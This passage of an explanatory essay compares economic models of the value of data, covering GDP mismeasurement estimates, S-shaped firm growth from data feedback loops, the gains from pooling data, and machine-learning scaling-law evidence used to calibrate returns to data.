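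Company accounts miss most of this value, because they include data only if the firm bought it. Farboodi and Veldkamp simulate a young firm that collects and buys data as it grows. Its book value falls from 85% to 70% of its market value, so the share missing from the books rises from 15% to 30%. They compare this with estimates by Crouzet and Eberly (2023), who found that intangible assets rose from 17% to 29% of US firms' value between the late 1980s and 2015, and find the similarity reassuring. The similarity is fairly weak support for their result, because the simulation follows one firm's data as it grows, while the estimates cover many firms over three decades and are based on research spending.

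### Paying with data

A customer who buys a loaf gives the bakery money and a little data. In a competitive market, a firm expands until the two together just cover the cost of the last unit. Leaving aside the cost of adapting to new data, the firm's best choice of capital implies:

price of a unit + value of the data it generates = cost of the last unit

If the last loaf costs $3.00 to make and its data is worth 5 cents to the bakery, the price is $2.95 and the customer pays the other 5 cents in data. This is data barter, and in principle every sale that leaves a record involves some of it. In Jones and Tonetti's economy with consumer ownership, the same bargain takes place as two separate payments, with customers paying a higher price and receiving a fee for their data.

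The same equation shows why a firm may produce at a price of zero. Suppose it costs an app developer 30 cents a month to serve one more user. If the user's data is worth 10 cents, the developer has to charge 20 cents. If the data is worth 30 cents, the app can be free, even if the developer never expects the user to pay, because the data covers the cost. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that a firm can gain from producing at a zero price if data sells for enough or if the firm collects enough data per unit produced (a high z).

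They also call a price of exactly zero a knife-edge case, because the value of the data would have to equal the cost. Yet thousands of apps are free, so something outside the model must be pushing prices to zero. Small payments are probably too much trouble to collect, and a negative price would attract people who want only the payment.

### Fitting the model to the US economy

GDP measures spending on final goods and services. If customers also give firms data in exchange for what they buy, GDP leaves out part of the value of those purchases. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate this missing value by fitting their model to US data for 2003 to 2018.

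| Input | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of firms' forecasts | Sales forecasts published by US public firms, compared with their actual sales | Average squared error of about 9% in 2003 and 4% in 2013 |
| Capital | Government estimates of nonresidential fixed assets | Yearly series |
| Drift of θ | A US productivity series | ρ = 0.98, σθ² = 0.0026 |
| Cost of adapting to new data | The link between firms' research spending and their market value | 0.5 to 7.5, depending on the year |
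| Value of data in the first year | An estimate of firms' investment in their own data in 2003 | $72 billion |
| Effect of uncertainty on investment | An experiment on firms | A one-point rise in uncertainty cuts investment by 7.5% |

They choose the remaining parameters so that the model also reproduces real GDP over the period.

The fall in forecast errors is the main evidence that firms know more than they used to. A squared error of 9% means a typical miss of 30% of sales, and 4% means a miss of 20%. Farboodi and Veldkamp also checked whether sales had become easier to predict, and found that firms' earnings had, if anything, become more volatile.

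In the experiment, Gorodnichenko, Kumar and Coibion (2023) gave some firms information about the economy and measured how the firms' investment plans changed. Their results determine how much a better forecast is worth in the model. But the experiment concerned uncertainty about the economy as a whole, and a firm might react quite differently to learning more about its own customers.

Farboodi and Veldkamp use the fitted model to compare a firm's value in each year with the value of an identical firm that unexpectedly loses all the data it gathered that year. The difference is the present value of one year's data. This value is not counted in GDP because customers handed over the data in exchange for lower prices. It was about 3% of GDP in 2003 and 6%, or roughly $1.2 trillion, in 2018.

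The value that a year's data produces within a single year roughly quadrupled, from 0.25% of GDP to about 1%, while the present value only doubled. Firms had more data by 2018, and data ages faster when it is abundant, so each year's new data stayed useful for less time. Farboodi and Veldkamp also calculate that if firms had no data, GDP would have been 12% lower in 2003 and 22% lower in 2018.

The calibration sets ι to 1, which means a seller would lose any data it sold, and firms don't trade data. The 3–6% estimate therefore doesn't account for nonrivalry and measures what data is worth to the firm that collected it. A firm that could also sell copies would value its data at least as much, so leaving out trade probably makes the estimate too low.

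### How sensitive the estimate is

The 3–6% range is the same in the 2024 draft and the accepted version, but the two differ on what could move it.

The estimated value of data depends considerably on the cost of adapting to new data. When Farboodi and Veldkamp replaced their yearly estimates of this cost with a single constant value in the 2024 draft, the value of data rose by 50 to 100%, which would put the 2018 figure between 9% and 12% of GDP. They nevertheless wrote in the main text of that draft that the level of the cost made little difference. In the accepted version, they corrected this to say that the level affects the size of the estimate but not its path over time.

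The interest rate affects the estimate mainly in the early years. In 2003 the value of data within one year was only about a tenth of its present value, so most of the estimate came from future years, which a higher interest rate discounts more heavily. By contrast, doubling the rate halfway through the period changes the estimate by less than 1% of GDP.

The starting value appears to contain an arithmetic slip. Farboodi and Veldkamp equate $72 billion with 0.25% of GDP in 2003, but US GDP that year was about $11.5 trillion, so the correct figure is about 0.6%. The 2024 draft tested starting values from 0.125% to 1%, and the estimate for 2018 stayed between just under 5% and 5.8%, so correcting the slip would probably lower it by less than one percentage point.

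Depreciation is harder to settle because the paper's versions disagree. In the accepted version, applying the 6.6% accounting rate undervalues data by about 50%. In the 2024 draft, it overvalues data by 50%, but the draft's own chart shows a lower value under the constant rate, so the accepted version is correct. If the accounting rate undervalues data, the true loss rate must usually be lower than 6.6%. Reading the 4% squared error directly as 1/Ω gives Ω = 25 and a loss rate of 2.5%, which is consistent with that.

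However, some of that 4% must come from shocks that no data could have predicted. Farboodi and Veldkamp don't separate this part from the error that data could reduce, because they argue that only the sum matters. The sum is enough to determine quality, but the loss rate depends on Ω alone. If half of the error were unpredictable, Ω would be 50 and the loss rate would be 8.3%, so using the accounting rate would overvalue data. The estimate of missing GDP would also be lower. A split like this seems plausible, but neither version tests one.

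### A lower estimate

Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) have since produced a much smaller estimate in *The Missing Value of Data*. They also start from firms' sales forecasts, but they count only the accuracy a firm adds to what anyone could have predicted from its published revenue. They put the missing value at about 1.5% of GDP and find that it has been fairly stable for two decades.

This figure deliberately counts the data twice. Suppose a shop swaps $1 of food for $1 of data. The swap adds nothing to GDP, although selling the two separately would have added $2. Half of the missing $2 is consumption that people paid for with data, and the other half is the firm's investment in a data asset. Firms with market power can get the data for a smaller discount, so less consumption is missing. With prices 50% above cost, the total would be 1.25% of GDP instead of 1.5%.

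Farboodi and Veldkamp count the value of the data once, so the comparable figure is 0.75% against their 3–6%. Most of the gap seems to come from how long data lasts. John Fernald points out in a published comment that data in the newer paper loses 75 to 80% of its value each year, so a year's data is worth little more than what it earns in that year. Farboodi and Veldkamp's estimate for a single year is about 1% of GDP in 2018, close to 0.75%.

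Fernald (2026), in *Comment on “The Missing Value of Data”*, thinks even 0.75% is too high. The benchmark for public knowledge uses only the previous year's revenue, but firms have more recent news when they publish their forecasts. Most firms issued their 2008 forecasts in the first three months of that year, when signs of a recession were already public, and the method attributes the accuracy they gained from those signs to private data. He reduces the estimate by a third, to about 0.5%.

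He also rejects the other half of the total, the missing consumption, because Bhutani and colleagues assume it rather than measure it. When the pharmacy chain CVS sells a customer with a discount card two $10 bottles of shampoo for the price of one, statisticians correctly record two bottles at $5 each, so no consumption is missing. The same objection applies to the bakery's 5-cent discount, and so to Farboodi and Veldkamp's claim that GDP undercounts nearly every sale. It is much weaker for free apps, which have no price to record.

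On this evidence, the missing value is between 0.5% and 6% of GDP, and the upper end depends on data staying useful for years. All of these estimates rely on how well firms predict their own sales, which is only one use of data. Fernald notes that Google's data is valuable mainly for other reasons, and cites a government estimate that investment in databases of every kind, which GDP currently leaves out, equals about 3% of GDP. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts proposes to include such databases at the cost of building them. Under that rule, the wages of the staff who maintain a bakery's sales records would count as investment, but the data its customers supplied would have no value of its own.

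## Why returns to data rise at first and then diminish

Each extra data point improves a firm's forecast by less than the one before, so data has diminishing returns as long as the firm stays the same size. But a firm with better forecasts usually grows, and a larger firm collects more data. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that this feedback can give a firm increasing returns while it has little data, but that returns diminish once it has a lot.

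### The data feedback loop within a firm

Consider the bakery chain again. If it looks only at this year's profit, it chooses the capital k (its ovens and shops) that makes P × A × k^α − r × k as large as possible. At the best choice, the last unit of capital earns just enough revenue to cover its rent r:

α × P × A × k^(α−1) = r

Solving for k^α, the number of loaves, gives:

loaves = (αPA/r)^(α/(1−α))

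With α = 0.4, the value for the US, the exponent is 2/3. If better forecasts raise quality A by 10%, the bakery makes about 6.6% more loaves and collects about 6.6% more data, which improves its next forecast. In the full model, the bakery makes more loaves than this formula implies because it also counts the future value of the data.

The next table follows this loop for a bakery. When its stock of knowledge, Ω, is 20, it typically misses the best share of rye by 22 percentage points, and its bread is worthless to customers. With perfect forecasts, its sales would add 10 units of knowledge a year. Tastes drift at the rate used in the US calibration.

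| Ω | Quality, relative to a perfect forecast | Knowledge gained from the year's sales | Knowledge lost to drift | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 5% | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 20% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 35 | 43% | 5.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 60% | 7.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 67 | 70% | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0 |

The net gain rises until Ω is about 36, because a bakery with bad bread improves quickly and sells much more as a result. After that, quality improves slowly while the losses from drift keep growing. At about 67, the year's new data only offsets those losses, and growth stops. A bakery that starts at 21 gains 1 unit in its first year, 4 in its seventh and 3.2 in its tenth, so its knowledge follows an S-shaped curve over time.

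### When growth is S-shaped

Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that a firm's net gain in knowledge rises with its stock at first, and later falls, under four conditions.

- The exponent on capital, α, is below one half. The exponent in the formula for loaves is then below 1, so sales respond most strongly to better quality when quality is very low.
- The firm can adapt to new data cheaply. Otherwise it grows slowly even when more data would pay.
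- Goods sell at a high enough price. The extra production that follows from a better forecast has to bring in more knowledge than the firm loses to drift.
- The value of an extra data point doesn't fall too steeply as the firm learns. This is a technical condition that keeps the firm interested in collecting more.

These conditions are sufficient for an S-shape, but they may not all be necessary. In an early draft of *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019) plot an S-shaped path for a firm with α exactly one half.

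For other parameter values, growth slows from the start. Farboodi and Veldkamp say this happens when there is a lot of learnable risk, but the proof in their 2024 draft doesn't establish which parameters matter, because its formula for the inflow of new data includes neither prices nor output. The reason is clearer in the bakery example. Suppose a baker with no data, who knows only the long-run average of tastes (Ω = 15), already makes bread 93% as good as a perfect forecast would allow. The net gain then falls throughout, from 9.6 units at Ω = 15 to 9.4 at 21 and 8.1 at 35. Growth is S-shaped only if forecasts make a large difference to whether a young firm has anything worth selling.

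In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the S-shape describes the growth of one data-poor firm whose rivals have finished growing, so good products are already plentiful and cheap. When all firms start with little data, the economy instead grows fastest at the beginning and slows steadily. Good products are scarce at first, and their high price encourages even unskilled firms to produce. Data is also expensive, which gives firms another reason to produce.

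If growth is S-shaped, there should be many small firms, some very large ones and few in between, because firms grow quickly through the middle sizes. Farboodi and Veldkamp leave it to others to measure how much of the actual gap between large and small firms comes from data. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, report that US firms' forecasts have become substantially more accurate since the early 2000s and that this improvement is closely linked to changes in firm size. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but also with a simpler explanation, that large firms can afford better forecasters.

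### Why entrants may have to lose money first

The bakery in the table has nothing to sell at Ω = 20. An owner who cares only about this year's profit won't open, so the bakery never collects the data that would improve its bread. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this a poverty trap. Only a firm that refuses to take a loss stays trapped permanently. A bakery that starts just above 20 escapes, though slowly.

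An owner who looks further ahead may bake at a loss to get data. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that if a firm with no data would make goods of negative quality, it must lose money before it can earn a profit. It could produce first and lose money on bad goods, buy data first and have no sales to cover the cost, or do both at once and lose even more. It can avoid a loss only by never producing goods or buying data.

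The result needs the strict condition that quality is negative, because the first unit of capital is extremely productive in this model. Leaving aside the cost of adapting to data, a firm with even slightly positive quality could make a small profit by staying tiny. However, the proof overstates what a newcomer knows. It sets the newcomer's starting precision at 1/σθ², about 385 with the US values, which is the most that any firm can carry from one year to the next. A newcomer who knew only the long-run average would start at 15 and make worse products, so early losses should be more common than the proof implies.

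In the accepted version's simulation, the young firm loses money only in its first period. In the 2019 draft, it loses money for four periods, and Farboodi and Veldkamp point out that it survives because it can easily raise money. Many real firms that lose money for years also lose their financing. A young firm that is short of money might therefore never invest in data systems, and so stay solvent but small. The draft adds that a shortage of data analysts could hold back all of a country's firms in this way, because hiring analysts would cost too much.

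Farboodi and Veldkamp compare the young firm in their model to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable. The comparison is loose because a new retailer also loses money on warehouses and low prices, and the $2.8 billion figure doesn't separate those costs from an investment in data.

A firm can escape the trap by buying data, which improves its forecasts without requiring any sales. Farboodi and Veldkamp show in the 2019 draft that firms that are bad at collecting data can still make good products if they can buy data throughout their lives. If established firms hoard their data, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, the smallest firms lose this option. Farboodi and Veldkamp suggest that a government could also collect data, for example through tax returns, and share it with small and mid-sized firms, as a version of the "big push" that economists often recommend for countries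 stuck in poverty.

### Why data alone cannot sustain growth

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, a country that accumulates machines grows until its yearly investment only replaces the machines that wear out. Farboodi and Veldkamp use four premises to argue that growth from accumulating data also stops if technology doesn't improve.

1. Firms use data only to make better forecasts.
2. A squared forecast error cannot fall below zero, and some of it may come from events that no data can predict.
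3. A firm with a perfect forecast would still make products of finite quality.
4. When quality is finite, firms choose a finite amount of capital.

Together these put an upper limit on output. Steady growth would eventually exceed any limit, since even at 1% a year output doubles every 70 years. So growth from data alone must fade.

The fourth premise follows from the formula for loaves, in which finite quality gives a finite number of loaves. In support of the third, Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that if people knew everything about tomorrow, the most they could do is produce today what they would otherwise have produced tomorrow. They also point out that none of the many economic models with perfect foresight has infinite output. The first premise is the most open to challenge, because firms also use data for other things, including research.

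Farboodi and Veldkamp also give the two conditions that would both have to hold for data to sustain growth without new technology:

- perfect forecasts would make output infinite;
- data available today would fully determine everything that matters to production tomorrow.

Suppose quality were 1 divided by the squared error. It would rise without limit as the error approached zero, so the first condition would hold. But if unpredictable shocks had a variance of only 0.05, the squared error could never fall below 0.05, and quality could never exceed 20.

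Meeting both conditions still wouldn't guarantee growth. Without the shocks, quality in this example would equal Ω. With α = 0.4 and a firm that considers only current profit, doubling Ω would raise the year's new data by just 59%. Since the firm can carry only a limited amount of old knowledge into the next year, its new data would eventually be too little to keep Ω rising.

Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that infinite data would have raised US GDP by almost 30% in 2003 but only 12% in 2018, because firms had already achieved much of the possible gain. These figures seem to assume that data could remove all forecast error. In the calibration, quality is 1.18 − 1.90 × the squared error, and output rises with quality to the power 5/3 as firms add capital. Cutting the squared error from 9%, its 2003 value, to zero raises output by 30%, and cutting it from 4% to zero raises output by 12%. If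 data could remove only half of that 4%, the remaining gain would be about 6%.

### When data feeds research

The conclusion changes if data helps firms to invent. Farboodi and Veldkamp extend the model so that a firm keeps the quality it has already reached and may add to it each year:

quality this year = quality last year + the larger of 0 and ΔA

The expected improvement is ΔA = Ā − 1/Ω − σu², where σu² is the variance of the shocks that no data can predict. The firm is now forecasting which improvement will work, and it keeps the old technology when the expected gain is negative. Suppose Ā is 0.08 and σu² is 0.05. A firm with Ω = 10 keeps the old technology because it expects to lose 0.07 from trying a new one. The expected gain turns positive when Ω is above about 33, and it approaches 0.03 a year as data grows without limit.

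More data still has diminishing returns, as it can never raise the yearly gain above 0.03. But the gains add up, because a discovery stays useful after the data behind it has gone out of date. If quality rises by a fixed 0.03 each year, its growth rate falls from 3% when quality is 1 to 0.75% when quality is 4. This doesn't meet the paper's definition of sustained growth, which requires the rate to stay above some minimum. Farboodi and Veldkamp note that a version in which each improvement multiplies quality could sustain exponential growth.

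Capital would do the same if research needed it, so Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that data isn't special in the long run. They doubt how much the exception applies to records of who bought what, and they write in their 2019 draft that such data is unlikely, by itself, to reveal a breakthrough technology. That is plausible for a bakery's sales records but much less so for medical images or laboratory results. It would help to know how much of each kind firms hold, and Farboodi and Veldkamp recommend measuring data used in research separately from other data, as statisticians already do with research spending.

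In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, published in *Management Science* in 2021, Lin William Cong, Danxia Xie and Longtian Zhang treat data as an input to innovation. Farboodi and Veldkamp accept this approach for studying growth and privacy, but object that data in such models raises productivity directly, without first improving a forecast. The difference matters most for firms that already have a great deal of data. If data works by improving forecasts, more of it barely speeds up these firms' research, because nearly all the remaining forecast error is unpredictable. A model without forecasts lacks this limit, so the gains need not run out at that point.

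### Three meanings of increasing returns

Economists use "increasing returns to data" for three different effects, and the two main models agree on only some of them.

| Effect | Jones and Tonetti | Farboodi and Veldkamp |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms reuse one dataset | Yes, and this is their main point | Partly, because a seller loses a fraction ι of the data it sells |
| One firm's sales and data feed each other | Yes, at every size, but weakly | Yes, while data is scarce and the conditions for S-shaped growth hold |
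| Data raises long-run growth | Yes, if firms share data and the population grows | No, unless data feeds research |

Jones and Tonetti attribute increasing returns to the reuse of nonrival data across firms. Farboodi and Veldkamp stress that the increasing returns in their model come from a loop within a single firm, which grows by learning from its own sales. Either effect could exist without the other.

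The Jones–Tonetti model also has a feedback loop, with a multiplier of 1/(1−η), but this multiplier is about 1.064 for small and large firms alike. The loop therefore can't explain why a small firm would stay small for years and then suddenly grow.

The two models differ less on long-run growth than they seem to. Jones and Tonetti say in the summary of a 2018 version of their paper that sharing data can lead to faster economic growth, whereas Farboodi and Veldkamp write in 2019 that treating data as information replaces long-run growth with stagnation. But long-run growth in Jones and Tonetti's formula is a multiple of population growth, so it is zero when the population is constant, however much data firms share. They also describe their results as almost entirely about the level of income, so neither model supports the idea that data can drive growth by itself.

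### Pooling data when returns are bounded

The models differ more sharply for firms that already have a lot of data. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, D^η, a hundred times as much data raises output by about 32% whether a firm starts with a little or a lot. If data only improves forecasts, that percentage gain must eventually shrink as a firm accumulates data.

A simple example shows when the gains from reuse survive bounded returns, as Jones and Tonetti suspect they do. Suppose 100 firms are forecasting the same target, each with its own independent data. Each firm's error variance is:

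1/Ω + 0.05

In one of their simulations, Farboodi and Veldkamp use 0.05 for the part of the prediction error that no data can remove. Precision adds up, so if 100 firms with Ω = 10 each pool their data, every firm can use the full Ω = 1,000.

| Ω of each firm | Error variance alone | Error variance after pooling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.051 | 66% |
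| 100 | 0.06 | 0.0501 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.05001 | 2% |

With the quality formula from the US calibration and prices held fixed, pooling would raise output by about 37% for firms that start at Ω = 10 and by 0.3% for firms that start at Ω = 1,000. So reuse brings a gain even when returns are bounded, but only for firms whose error is still mostly learnable.

When data are used for forecasting, the extra growth from reuse does not last. Suppose the number of firms rises from 100 to 10,000, each with Ω = 10, and every firm shares all its data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the larger pool of data raises output per person by 34%. In the forecasting example, it lowers the error variance by only 2%, from 0.051 to 0.05001, and further increases in the number of firms do almost nothing. A few partners are usually enough to get most of the benefit. Pooling data among ten firms with Ω = 10 reduces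 the error variance by 60%, compared with 66% for a hundred firms.

The example also assumes that the firms make independent mistakes. If they all collect data in the same way, they may share a bias that pooling can't average out. When 40% of each firm's learnable error is common to all of them, pooling data from 100 firms at Ω = 10 lowers the total error variance by 40% instead of 66%.

How much sharing helps therefore depends on how much firms already know about the particular thing they want to forecast, and even a large dataset can contain very little information about some things. A big hospital might have Ω = 1,000 for common moles and Ω = 10 for a rare cancer. It would gain almost nothing by pooling its mole images but a great deal by pooling its cancer images.

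A faster-changing target also limits how much knowledge a firm can carry forward. If the yearly change in the target has a variance of 0.1, a firm can carry a stock of knowledge of at most 10 into the next year. Unless it collects a lot of new data every year, its stock will keep falling back to the range in the table where pooling helps most.

When firms with different amounts of data pool it, the firm with less data gains more. If a newcomer with Ω = 10 pools its data with an incumbent that has Ω = 1,000, the newcomer's error falls by 66% and the incumbent's by 0.02%. Even if the incumbent doesn't fear competition, it has almost no reason to swap data and will want money instead.

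Pooling can make the largest difference when the data is used for research. In the earlier example, a firm needed Ω above 33 to make it worth trying to improve its technology. A hundred firms with Ω = 10 would each keep their old technology, but if they pooled their data, each could expect to improve quality by 0.029 a year. Firms that already had Ω = 1,000 would improve at that rate without pooling, and pooling would raise it only to 0.03.

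## Measured returns to data in forecasting and machine learning

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, forecast error cannot fall below a minimum, because no data can predict some events. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, D^η, data can raise output without limit. Measurements can help choose between them. If every doubling of the data cuts error by the same percentage, error follows a power law and the Jones–Tonetti form is a fair description. If the percentage shrinks as data accumulates, error is approaching a minimum, as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model.

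### Why the two curves are hard to tell apart

With n examples to learn from, the two possibilities are:

- power law: error = a × n^(−β)
- power law with a floor: error = c + a × n^(−β)

Here a is a constant, c is the floor, and the exponent β measures how fast error falls. On a chart with log scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by ten, the pure power law is a straight line with slope −β. The curve with a floor slopes down and then levels off at height c.

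The bend may lie far outside the range that anyone has measured. The table compares a pure power law with a curve whose error never falls below half its starting value. Both curves have an error of 1 at 10 million images and equal errors at 300 million, the range of the best-known experiment on images.

| Images | No floor, β = 0.082 | Floor at 0.5, β = 0.196 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
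| 30 million | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100 million | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 300 million | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 30 billion | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 3 trillion | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Up to 300 million images, the curves differ by about 0.01, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. At 30 billion, the gap is obvious. The curve with a floor also has more than twice the exponent of the straight line it resembles, so a small measured exponent can mean either slow learning or fast learning towards a high floor. *How much data do you need?* (2024) makes the related point that the exponent that best fits a limited set of measurements can be quite different from the one that best predicts error on more data.

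### Sales forecasts and search logs

Economists most often cite evidence from Amazon. Bajari, Chernozhukov, Hortacsu and Suzuki (2018) studied the company's weekly sales forecasts and separately examined the gains from a longer history of each product and from more products in a category. Jones and Tonetti report that forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data. If this means that four times as many weeks halves the typical error, it is what Farboodi and Veldkamp's model implies when tastes drift slowly, because each week then adds the same amount of precision.

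Having more products in a category barely improved Amazon's forecasts. This counts against a model in which every firm learns from every other firm's customers, though Amazon is an imperfect test of it. A company with many products may already have learned what they have in common, and a shop with ten products might gain a lot from the records of another ten.

Veldkamp and Chung also report that Amazon's forecasts improved over the years even with the number of weeks and products held fixed, which suggests better models and technology. Farboodi and Veldkamp's estimate of the value of data in the US economy relies on the fall in firms' forecast errors between 2003 and 2013. If other firms' methods improved as Amazon's did, some of that fall came from better methods rather than from data.

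Chiou and Tucker (2017) studied whether search engines give more accurate results when they keep their logs for longer. They found little evidence of a large effect, according to Jones and Tonetti. The finding fits a floor on prediction error, but it fits rapid ageing of data just as well, because last year's searches may be of little use in predicting what people want today. The study also covered companies that already had enormous logs, so it doesn't show how much the same logs would be worth to a newcomer.

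### Images, speech and text

Machine learning allows cleaner experiments, because researchers can train the same kind of model on increasing amounts of one dataset. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues used a Google collection of 300 million images that software had sorted into 18,291 categories. They trained models on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then adapted each model to standard tests such as finding objects in a photograph. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of points.

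A logarithmic curve can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually take the score past 100%. Over a thirtyfold range, however, it looks much like a power law, with or without a floor.

The same experiment shows that the number of images can be a poor guide to how well a model performs. A model trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, an older collection whose labels people had checked, scored 34.3 on the object test, while one trained on 300 million images scored 36.7. If error is 100 minus the score, 250 times as many images reduced it by less than 4%. About a fifth of the labels in the larger set were wrong, and the model went through those images only four times, which took two months on 50 processors. Sun and colleagues think their results understate the gains possible from the larger set.

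*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) is further evidence that data quality matters. Google researchers replaced the 300 million images with a set of nearly 3 billion, and their models improved even with nothing else changed. The improvement appeared before a model had gone through the smaller set once. Neither model had seen any image twice by then, so the gain must have come from which images and labels the larger set contained rather than how many.

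The broadest measurements come from the Chinese company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) shuffled several datasets and cut each into subsets, each about twice the size of the last. For every subset, they trained models of many sizes and kept the best one, using about 50 years of processor time in all. Error fell as a power law on every task as the dataset grew, but the exponents differed widely. The last two columns of the table show what each exponent implies for doubling the data and for pooling 100 datasets of equal size.

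| Task | What counts as error | β | Cut from doubling the data | Cut from pooling 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Average surprise at the actual word | 0.066 | 4% | 26% |
| Predicting the next character | Average surprise at the actual character | 0.094 | 6% | 35% |
| Translating German to English | Wrong words or parts of words | 0.128 | 8% | 45% |
| Transcribing speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 19% | 75% |
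| Naming the object in an image | First guess wrong | 0.309 | 19% | 76% |
| Naming the object in an image | All of five guesses wrong | 0.488 | 29% | 89% |

The gains from pooling look large, but the experiment favours pooling because shuffling made every subset a representative sample of the same dataset. This matches Jones and Tonetti's assumption that all firms' data is equally useful. Amazon's product categories are closer to the data that separate firms could share with one another.

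The measured exponents are all smaller than theory predicted. The statistical results that Hestness and colleagues review mostly give an exponent of 0.5 or 1, and Farboodi and Veldkamp's model gives 1 for the learnable part of the squared error when the target doesn't change. One plausible reason for the gap is that the firm in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model estimates a single number, whereas an image classifier has to learn thousands of things, some of which rarely appear in the data. Google's 300 million images included more than 2 million flowers but only 131 train conductors. The error on flowers may be close to its floor while the error on train conductors has barely begun to fall. The average of many such curves can keep declining slowly over a very wide range of dataset sizes, so the overall error can follow a power law even if the error on each task has a floor.

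The Baidu curves are also flat at the beginning. With fewer than about 25 images of each kind of object, the models did no better than guessing. Returns to data rise at this point even without a data feedback loop, because the first few examples are useful only when combined with more. Three hospitals with ten images each of some condition might need to pool them to train a model that does better than guessing.

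With large amounts of data, a curve can flatten because the model is too small. In the speech experiment, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters kept improving on far more data. Joulin and colleagues at Facebook found in 2015 that performance on an object test stopped rising at 100 million photographs. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to small models, though the photographs also came from a single website and had noisier labels. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, the largest model gained about 3 points from the extra images and the smallest gained about 1.9.

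So an apparent floor on prediction error may come from a shortage of computing power. A firm that can afford only a small model will gain little from a large pool of shared data, however cheap the data is. Jones and Tonetti's simple formula leaves out this limit because labour is its only input besides data.

Hestness and colleagues think most real-world tasks probably have a floor below which more data cannot reduce error, partly because some labels are wrong. They reached such a floor only on toy problems. On real tasks, their evidence favours a power law across the dataset sizes they could test, but a distant floor would be hard to detect at those sizes.

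### How Jones and Tonetti choose η

Jones and Tonetti base their value of η on a guess about data's share of GDP. With σ = 4, data's share of spending in their model is 0.75 × η/(1 − η). They guess that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP, which gives η = 0.0625, and they take 10% as a firm upper limit, which gives 0.1176. They settle on 0.06 and also test 0.03 and 0.12, somewhat preferring the two lower values. The share doesn't depend on how much data firms sell to one another, so the method works whether or not firms hoard data.

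The result depends heavily on this guess. The next table gives η and the resulting gain from full sharing in the 100-firm example for different shares.

| Data's share of GDP | η | Gain in output per person from full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.007 | 3% |
| 3% | 0.038 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.0625 | 36% |
| 10% | 0.118 | 85% |

The 0.5% is Fernald's figure for the data that GDP misses, and the 3% is the government estimate he cites for investment in databases. Neither exactly measures the quantity in the formula, which is everything that data earns, but they are the nearest measurements available. Both are below 5%, so the baseline of 0.06 looks like it is in the upper part of a reasonable range.

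As support, Jones and Tonetti use image-recognition scores from Sun and colleagues' Google study and from the Facebook study. They define error as one minus the score and estimate β for five sets of results, getting values from 0.033 to 0.143 with a mean of 0.082. They write that the power law fits well and that error shows no tendency to level off at high numbers of images, "at least in the Google study". That qualification excludes the Facebook study, in which Sun and colleagues saw a plateau. The Google study covers 10 to 300 million images, and over that range a curve with a floor at half the starting error would have fitted almost equally well.

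Their summary of the result also has a small slip. They write that at the mean exponent a doubling of the data cuts the error rate by 5.9%. The formula gives:

1 − 2^(−0.082) = 0.055, or 5.5%

Accuracy, measured as the inverse of the error, rises by 2^0.082 − 1, or about 5.8% (5.9% if the mean was slightly above 0.082 before rounding). They seem to have reported this rise in accuracy as a fall in the error itself. None of their other results depend on this figure.

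### Why an error exponent is not η

β describes how fast error falls, and η describes how fast output rises. To get from one to the other, we need to know what a smaller error is worth. If productivity is the inverse of the error, so that half the error means twice the output, then η equals β. Jones and Tonetti point out that there is no reason to expect this. Suppose instead that productivity equals error^(−γ). Then η = γ × β, and with β = 0.082 a γ of one quarter gives η = 0.02, while a γ of 2 gives 0.16. Nobody has measured γ, which is why they prefer the calibration from GDP and use the image results only as support for the power-law form.

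Farboodi and Veldkamp's calibration suggests that the effect on output could be small. If doubling the data cuts the squared error by 5.5%, their formula for quality implies that output rises by 1.6% at a firm that starts with a squared error of 9%, and by 0.6% at one that starts at 4%. With η = 0.06, output would rise by 4.2% at either firm. A single η can't express the fact that the same learning curve raises output less at a firm that already forecasts well.

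The exponent also depends on the error measure. For Baidu's object-recognition models, it was 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when any of five guesses could be right. The models and data were the same in both cases, so at most one of these numbers can equal η, and which one depends on whether a customer wants a single answer or a shortlist.

A product's usefulness can also rise in steps as data accumulates. In an example from Jones and Tonetti, a little driving data lets a car brake automatically in an emergency, and much more lets it drive itself on a motorway. The error may fall smoothly between these points while the product's value jumps. Jones and Tonetti also expect firms to find new uses for data as it becomes plentiful, which would sustain η even where returns on any one task were diminishing.

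Estimates for whole firms avoid the problem by measuring productivity directly, but they lack a measure of data. Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2016), cited in Farboodi and Veldkamp's *Data and Markets* (2022), surveyed firms about their management and found that those relying more on data in decisions were at least 3% more productive on average. If these firms had twice as much data as the others, a 3% gap would imply η = 0.043. If they had ten times as much, it would imply 0.013. The survey doesn't show how much more data they had, and well-managed firms may both use data and be productive for other reasons.

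### Data, methods and computing power in language models

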